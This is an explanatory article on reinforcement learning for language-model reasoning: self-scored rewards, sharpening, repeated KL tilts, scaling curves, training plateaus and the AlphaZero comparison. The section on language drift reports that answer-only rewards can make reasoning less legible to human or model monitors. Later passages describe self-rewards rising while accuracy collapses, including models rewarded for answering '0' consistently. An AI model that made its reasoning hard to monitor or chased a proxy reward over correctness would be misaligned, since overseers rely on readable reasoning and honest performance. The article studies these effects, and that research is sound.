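When no checker exists, a common way to score a model's answers is to sample many of them and reward the most frequent. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from a small Qwen model. The most frequent answers were mostly right and the rarest mostly wrong, but those in between were unreliable.

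In the four-answer example, the majority answer, A, is wrong. Rewarding it would push its probability toward 100% and accuracy toward zero, while the reward rose to its maximum. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports similar failures in long training runs. When the reward came from majority voting, it jumped and then performance fell. When the reward was the model's own certainty, training collapsed.

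Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed a theory of when this kind of training can work. It can't add information about the task, but it can make existing knowledge easier to use. A model can quickly compute the probability of a complete response that someone gives it, while finding its single most probable response can be extremely hard. Huang and colleagues use that probability as the score:

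$$r(y) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

They call training toward high values of this score "sharpening." With a KL penalty, the optimum is the power distribution that Karan and Du sampled from. In the four-answer example, that distribution cut accuracy to about 0.05%. The theory guarantees that training finds the most likely response, but not that this response is good, which is a separate assumption.

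Finding it also depends on coverage, which here means

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where y*(x) is the base model's most probable response to prompt x. For one prompt, this is the average number of draws needed to see that response. It is 1.7 in the four-answer example, but a million if the likeliest response has a probability of one in a million. The average hides nothing of this sort. If half the prompts have a top response at 50% and the other half at one in a million, the coefficient is about 500,000.

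Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and reads its probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C_cov/ε², where ε is the share of prompts on which it may fail. A simple method that draws many responses per prompt, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes on the results comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unfamiliar responses can sometimes need fewer samples, because the model it samples from changes during training.

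In experiments on six tasks with seven models, Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses and kept the most probable one. This often worked better than choosing the most probable token at each step. They also show that, for one model on MATH, correct responses tended to be more probable than incorrect ones, the condition that the four-answer example violates.

### Why reasoning can drift from ordinary language

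Even a perfect check of the final answer leaves the reasoning before it unscored. If z is the reasoning and y the correct answer, the average reward on a prompt is

$$\sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

When the score depends only on the final answer, any reasoning that leads to the right answer counts equally, whether or not a person can follow it. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) measure drift by the KL divergence from human language to the model's, averaged over prompts. They prove that rewarding only the answer sets no upper limit on drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does, because it ties the model to a fixed set of texts.

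Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The theorem doesn't show that a model's reasoning must become hard for people monitoring it to read, because, as they acknowledge, changes in the answers alone can produce the result. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time. A model that answers correctly 99% of the time has a divergence of 1.2 nats from them, even if it writes perfect English. As its accuracy approaches 100%, the divergence grows without limit, because the model stops making a mistake that people make. Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish how much drift a useful level of reward requires.

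Their experiments address the wording more directly. They trained three purely pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using either DAPO or supervised fine-tuning, with five runs of each. Then they gave three other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the trained model's answer. They counted the reasoning as more legible when the answer was easier to guess.

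| Model | Base accuracy | After DAPO | Reasoning after DAPO, compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | Less legible |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | Less legible |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | About the same |

The base accuracies count a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because the base models kept writing new questions after they had answered. Much of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn more of the task itself, and they were the only models whose reasoning drifted. In one example, the trained Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

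Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when the task is new to the model and training can't just elicit an ability it already has. The result held when they compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, so differences in arithmetic ability don't fully explain it. But the conclusion rests on three small models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two models in more than starting accuracy.

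Llama and Gemma models trained in separate DAPO runs were also worse at reading one another's reasoning than models fine-tuned in separate runs, so each DAPO run seems to have changed the reasoning in a different way. A second model trained on the same problems may therefore be a poor monitor for the first. Rewarding readable text can help. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance.

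## Does repeating the loop keep improving the model?

With a KL penalty, ideal training on a fixed reward produces the exponential tilt of the base model. Developers can then train again from that model, penalizing drift from it instead of from the original.

### Repeated tilts

If every round reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same, each round multiplies a response's probability by e^{r/β} and rescales. After T rounds the factors combine:

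$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{T\, r(y)/\beta}$$

Repeating the loop therefore gives the same distribution as a single round with a weaker penalty. For example, ten rounds with β = 1 give the same distribution as one round with β = 0.1.

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each round multiplies the odds of success by e^{1/β}. On a logarithmic scale, this means adding a constant:

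$$\log \frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \log \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{T}{\beta}$$

With β of about 0.22, each round multiplies the odds by 99. A model that starts at 1% then improves as follows:

| Rounds | Odds of success | Success rate | Gain in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 49 points |
| 2 | 99 to 1 | 99% | 49 points |
| 3 | 9,801 to 1 | 99.99% | 1 point |

That last percentage point can still matter. If a task has 200 such steps and all of them must succeed, it raises the chance of finishing from 13% to 98%.

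Progress is just as hard to see when success rates are very low. A success rate of one in a million rises to about one in 10,000, then to 1%, then to 49%. Suppose half the problems in a test start at 1% and the other half at one in a trillion. The average score reaches about 50% after two rounds, stays there through the fifth, and jumps to 74% in the sixth. A flat score therefore doesn't prove that the ideal process has finished. Actual training would never sample a success on the harder half, so the score would stay flat unless practice on other problems helped.

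Real updates also don't all push equally hard. In a model with one right and one wrong answer, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer, so it shrinks as p approaches 1. With exact gradient steps of size 1, raising p from 1% to 50% takes about 55 steps, and so does raising it from 50% to 99%. Going from 99% to 99.99% takes about 4,850. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, reduces these counts to roughly 10, 10 and 90.

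### Measured curves

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to real training runs:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R is the average single-try success rate on held-out problems, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If g is the fraction of the possible gain made so far, the formula becomes

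$$\frac{g}{1-g} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

So the log-odds of g rise by a constant each time compute doubles, which is much slower than the ideal case, where they rise by a constant every round. For ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend, one fit gave B = 2.01. At that value, compute must increase about tenfold to take g from 1% to 50%, tenfold again to reach 99%, and tenfold again to reach 99.99%.

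The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In its longest run, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. In a separate comparison of recipes, ScaleRL had the highest fitted ceiling, at 61%. Three repeats of the recipe suggested a margin of error of about 2 points. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the 61% ceiling applies to that collection and is weak evidence about other tasks.

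A short run can't reliably show where improvement will stop, which is partly why Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines to their chess results. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same ambiguity with a language model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a purely pretrained model, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. They then fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps, and both fits explained more than 99% of the variation on average. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off as the S-curve predicted.

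Cheng and colleagues derive both curves from a simplified model of how training shifts probability between strategies, but only as approximations over a limited range, so the derivation can't show whether a long run will level off. They also cite Meta's 2026 report on Muse Spark, where the model's training scores kept rising with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Smaller experiments differ on whether more training keeps helping. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run that restarted from an apparent plateau with a constant learning rate. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 more steps, so the plateau wasn't the model's limit. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trained a model to suggest ideas to a second model that wrote the answers. Success over 128 tries rose for about 200 steps, then hovered between 38% and 40% through step 900. *The Debate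 on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats a complaint that many studies stop after only a few hundred steps, which would make it hard to tell a temporary plateau from a lasting one.

### Thousands of steps

NVIDIA's ProRL is the best-known attempt to keep repeating the loop. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The training used 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours in eight consecutive stages. Khatri and colleagues put ProRL's length at about 2,000 steps.

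When the researchers extended the first stage with the same settings, scores on programming contest problems dropped sharply. Whenever scores fell or stopped improving, they made the current model the new reference for the KL penalty and cleared the optimizer's stored state, often changing something else at the same time. After the model started repeating its answers without stopping, they penalized responses that didn't end properly. Later they raised the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 32, and in the last stage they doubled the context window.

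The resets look like the rounds in the repeated-tilt calculation, but we can't use that calculation to explain why they helped. The penalty's strength was only 0.0001, so even one tilt would have multiplied the odds of a right answer by e^{10,000}. The fixed reference must have slowed training for another reason. A KL penalty also grows when the model drifts in ways that don't raise its reward, and the researchers saw the penalty come to dominate the updates as training went on. Each reset also cleared the optimizer's state, so we can't tell which change helped.

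Single-try accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 25.1 in science. The score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points, but part of that gain came from better formatting, since the starting model had put its answers in the wrong kind of marker even on simple arithmetic. On harder puzzles, such as games and abstract pattern tasks, the model often made no meaningful progress, which the researchers attributed to missing skills or background knowledge. In the last stage, scores on hard mathematics such as AIME improved only marginally, while other areas gained more.

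A second version, ProRL v2, continued to 3,000 steps. In the counts by Wu and colleagues, this version lost many more problems than it gained.

### What causes a plateau?

ProRL v2 had stopped improving by step 3,000, and two groups then got it moving again in different ways.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) replaced the old problems with 400 handwritten "environments", programs that generate problems and check the answers. In one, for example, the model has to sort a list, and the lists get longer once it gets 90% right at the current hardest level. ProRL v2 gained an average of 3.37 points across six tests of mathematics, programming and logic after 1,100 GPU-hours of this training. Continuing to train it on the old problems had added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours.

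Difficulty explains some of this. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model on sorting problems of fixed, low difficulty, every answer in every group was eventually correct, and learning stopped. Variety also mattered. Although a single environment can generate unlimited problems, training on 256 environments led to better results on 50 unseen ones than training on 16, 4 or 1.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, kept the problems and changed the recipe, drawing 512 answers per problem instead of 16:

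| Training after ProRL v2 | Extra hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 answers per problem | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 answers per problem | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 answers per problem | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

These gains are small but probably real. In a paired comparison of more than 10,000 results at roughly equal compute, the larger groups scored 0.33 points higher, far more than chance would produce. Part of the advantage comes from hardware efficiency, because GPUs generated answers about twice as fast in large groups.

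The two results cast some doubt on the idea that ProRL v2 had run out of problems to learn from. With 16 answers per problem, 41% of the samples still passed the filter that removes groups with identical scores, so training still had many differences in score to learn from. Perhaps many of these were occasional mistakes on problems the model could usually solve, and correcting them taught it little that helped on the tests.

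Khatri and colleagues found that several other parts of a recipe affect its ceiling. Calculating the final layer's output with higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling of their early recipe from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer responses also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. But when they removed improvements one at a time from the finished recipe, most versions ended near the same ceiling, so a good recipe seems to tolerate one weak part. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists precision, loss design and the number of samples among the choices that mainly affect speed. That matches the results from the finished recipe better than those from the early recipe or *BroRL*.

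Some limits do come from the model. When Khatri and colleagues trained Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model, with the same recipe, it had a higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models after all their training. On some tasks, the best scores quickly reached a stable limit that depended on model size, but in mathematics the limit kept rising over time. A ceiling in mathematics may therefore reflect current methods more than model size.

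The gains also depend on what the model learned earlier. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) reports that, on synthetic reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to solve a problem within 128 tries only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were hard but within reach. With the same compute, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks.

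### Where new information comes from

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, limits what a closed loop can learn. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; Y)$$

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Let X be a fact about the world, Y the base model, and Z a model trained only on the base model's outputs and its own scores for them. Then Z can't contain more information about X than the base model did.

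Suppose a model gives each of 365 dates the same probability of being someone's birthday. Training on its own votes could make it certain of one date, but that date would have only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A checker that marks each guess "right" or "wrong" adds information from outside the loop, because its scores depend on the actual birthday. The model would still need about 183 guesses on average to find the date, even if it never repeated one, while a teacher could state the date in one sentence.

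A right-or-wrong score on an answer with success rate p carries at most

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%, and about 0.0015 bits at 99.99%. The correctness scores for R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers thus held at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. Harder problems help a strong model by bringing its success rate back toward the middle. An error message from a program or a page from a search engine can contain thousands of bits, though this information enters the model's parameters only if training changes them in response.

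A model can still improve without outside information. Under the inequality, anything that could be computed from the model counts as information it already has, however much computation that takes. For example, the rules of arithmetic determine the product of two large numbers, so a model that knows the rules already has that information, even if it usually gets the multiplication wrong. Training it to multiply reliably improves its skill without adding information. Similarly, a proof checker may reveal nothing that the axioms don't already imply, but it saves the model a lot of work. The inequality therefore seriously limits learning facts, but limits learning to reason much less.

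### When the model scores itself

Majority voting is a closed loop of this kind. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies the repeated-tilt calculation to it. Each round raises the log-odds of the most common answer. If the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 1, so the model ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start.

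The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, on a standard set of about 17,000 math problems. At first, training on the voting reward worked as well as training on the true answers. Then the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried four other ways for the model to score itself and tuned the settings of each. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

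The scores failed in different ways. Rewarding a response's total probability produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because a model can predict repeated text with high confidence.

Sharpening the model on one problem can still help it with another. When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems separately, its most likely answer switched between right and wrong on only three. But they also trained it separately on six problems where the response it scored highest was mostly wrong, and each time it learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which studies when majority votes can replace a checker, says it is unsettled when such training works.

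The number of training problems also affects whether the model collapses. He et al. found that small datasets avoided collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) likewise reports that collapse grows with the size of the training set, which isn't predicted by theories that treat each problem separately. But it also finds that sharpening that carries over between problems protects the model, so more data doesn't always do harm.

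*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives an example of how training on majority votes can reinforce the same wrong answer across different problems. By step 846, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 both to a question about a sugar solution and to one about the top speed of a wheel, even though its reasoning had reached the right answer each time. Because all its samples agreed on 0, they received full reward, and every problem where this happens strengthens the habit of answering 0.

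*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that voting will help as long as the majority answer is better than a typical single answer. Successful training removes this advantage, because once all the samples agree, the majority answer is the same as any one of them. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that performance with voting peaked early and then declined sharply, especially on harder questions. Its method, which uses rephrased versions of each question, kept accuracy stable. A model that answered 0 to everything would still give matching answers to the rephrased questions, so the method makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

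He and colleagues see more promise in tasks where checking is easier than solving. For example, a computer can test a proposed integral by evaluating it at a few points, even if the integral was hard to find. In a preliminary experiment with this type of reward, the model kept improving without the collapse they saw elsewhere.

### Training on unfiltered output

If developers train a model on its own output without scoring or selecting responses, every response in effect gets the same reward. The tilt then has no effect on the distribution, but random sampling still changes it.

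Suppose each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies in n texts from the previous one. Two draws from the new model come from the same training text with probability 1/n. Otherwise they are like two draws from the old model. The chance D that two draws differ therefore shrinks, on average, every round:

$$D_T = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^T D_0$$

With 1,000 texts per round, half of this variety disappears in about 690 rounds. Rare responses can disappear much sooner. A response with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being absent from the first 1,000 texts, and if it is absent, it can never come back.

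Real networks generalize from their training text, so they don't follow this formula exactly. They may keep some responses that the sample missed, but they may also make new mistakes that the next model copies. Adding fresh human text in each round can restore lost responses. Keeping only the outputs that pass an outside check adds information about which are correct, but it can't recover a correct response that was never sampled.

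### The comparison with AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, shows how far a loop can go without human examples. Shen and colleagues recount that the earlier AlphaGo began by imitating human players, while AlphaZero dropped that stage and learned by playing against itself. The rules of the game determined the winner, and AlphaZero's opponent improved whenever it did. Before each move, a search explored many continuations, and the network then learned to predict the move the search selected.

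An improving opponent avoids the diminishing returns in the log-odds calculation. On a fixed test, a model at 99% can gain only one more percentage point. A player that beats its old version 99% of the time can switch to playing its new version, which returns its win rate to 50%. The next equal push in log-odds then raises the win rate by 49 percentage points again, and each result again provides up to one bit of information. Chess ratings use a similar log-odds scale, which has no upper limit and where a 99% score corresponds to a lead of about 800 rating points.

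Search gives the network a better target to learn from than its own first choice. Best-of-N with an exact checker is a simple version of this for language models. If a model could learn to match its best-of-16 results in a single try, its success rate would rise from 1% to 15% after one round, 92% after two, and nearly 100% after three. AlphaZero's search does more than best-of-N because it evaluates unfinished lines of play and focuses on the promising ones, while best-of-N generates each whole solution without using information from the others.

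Self-play doesn't violate the data-processing inequality either. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero developed its skill from the rules it was given.

Language tasks have these advantages to very different degrees:

| Task | Exact reward | Challenge that grows with the model | Search that improves each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Yes, for a fixed statement | Only with a supply of harder statements | Possible, since a program can check each step |
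| Generated puzzles | Usually | Yes, if difficulty adapts | Possible, but uncommon in training |
| Programming | Partly, since tests miss errors | Only with new tasks | Partly, by running and revising code |
| Mathematics with known answers | For the final answer only | No, the set is usually fixed | Rarely, since nothing checks the steps |
| Advice and creative writing | No | No | Only with an imperfect scorer |

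Several projects try to make problems harder as the model improves by having one model write them for another. R-Zero rewards the problem writer when the solver is about 50% confident, which resembles playing an evenly matched opponent. But the solver learns from majority votes, which can be wrong, so its reward isn't exact. Absolute Zero comes closer to AlphaZero because models write programming tasks and the correct results come from running the code. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of mathematics problems that software had translated into a formal language, so it had an exact checker and a very large supply of problems.

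Even where a task has all three advantages, language models can't start from nothing as AlphaZero did. A chess player that picks legal moves at random sometimes wins, but random text almost never contains a correct proof. Shen and colleagues give this as the reason reinforcement learning on language models starts from a pretrained model.
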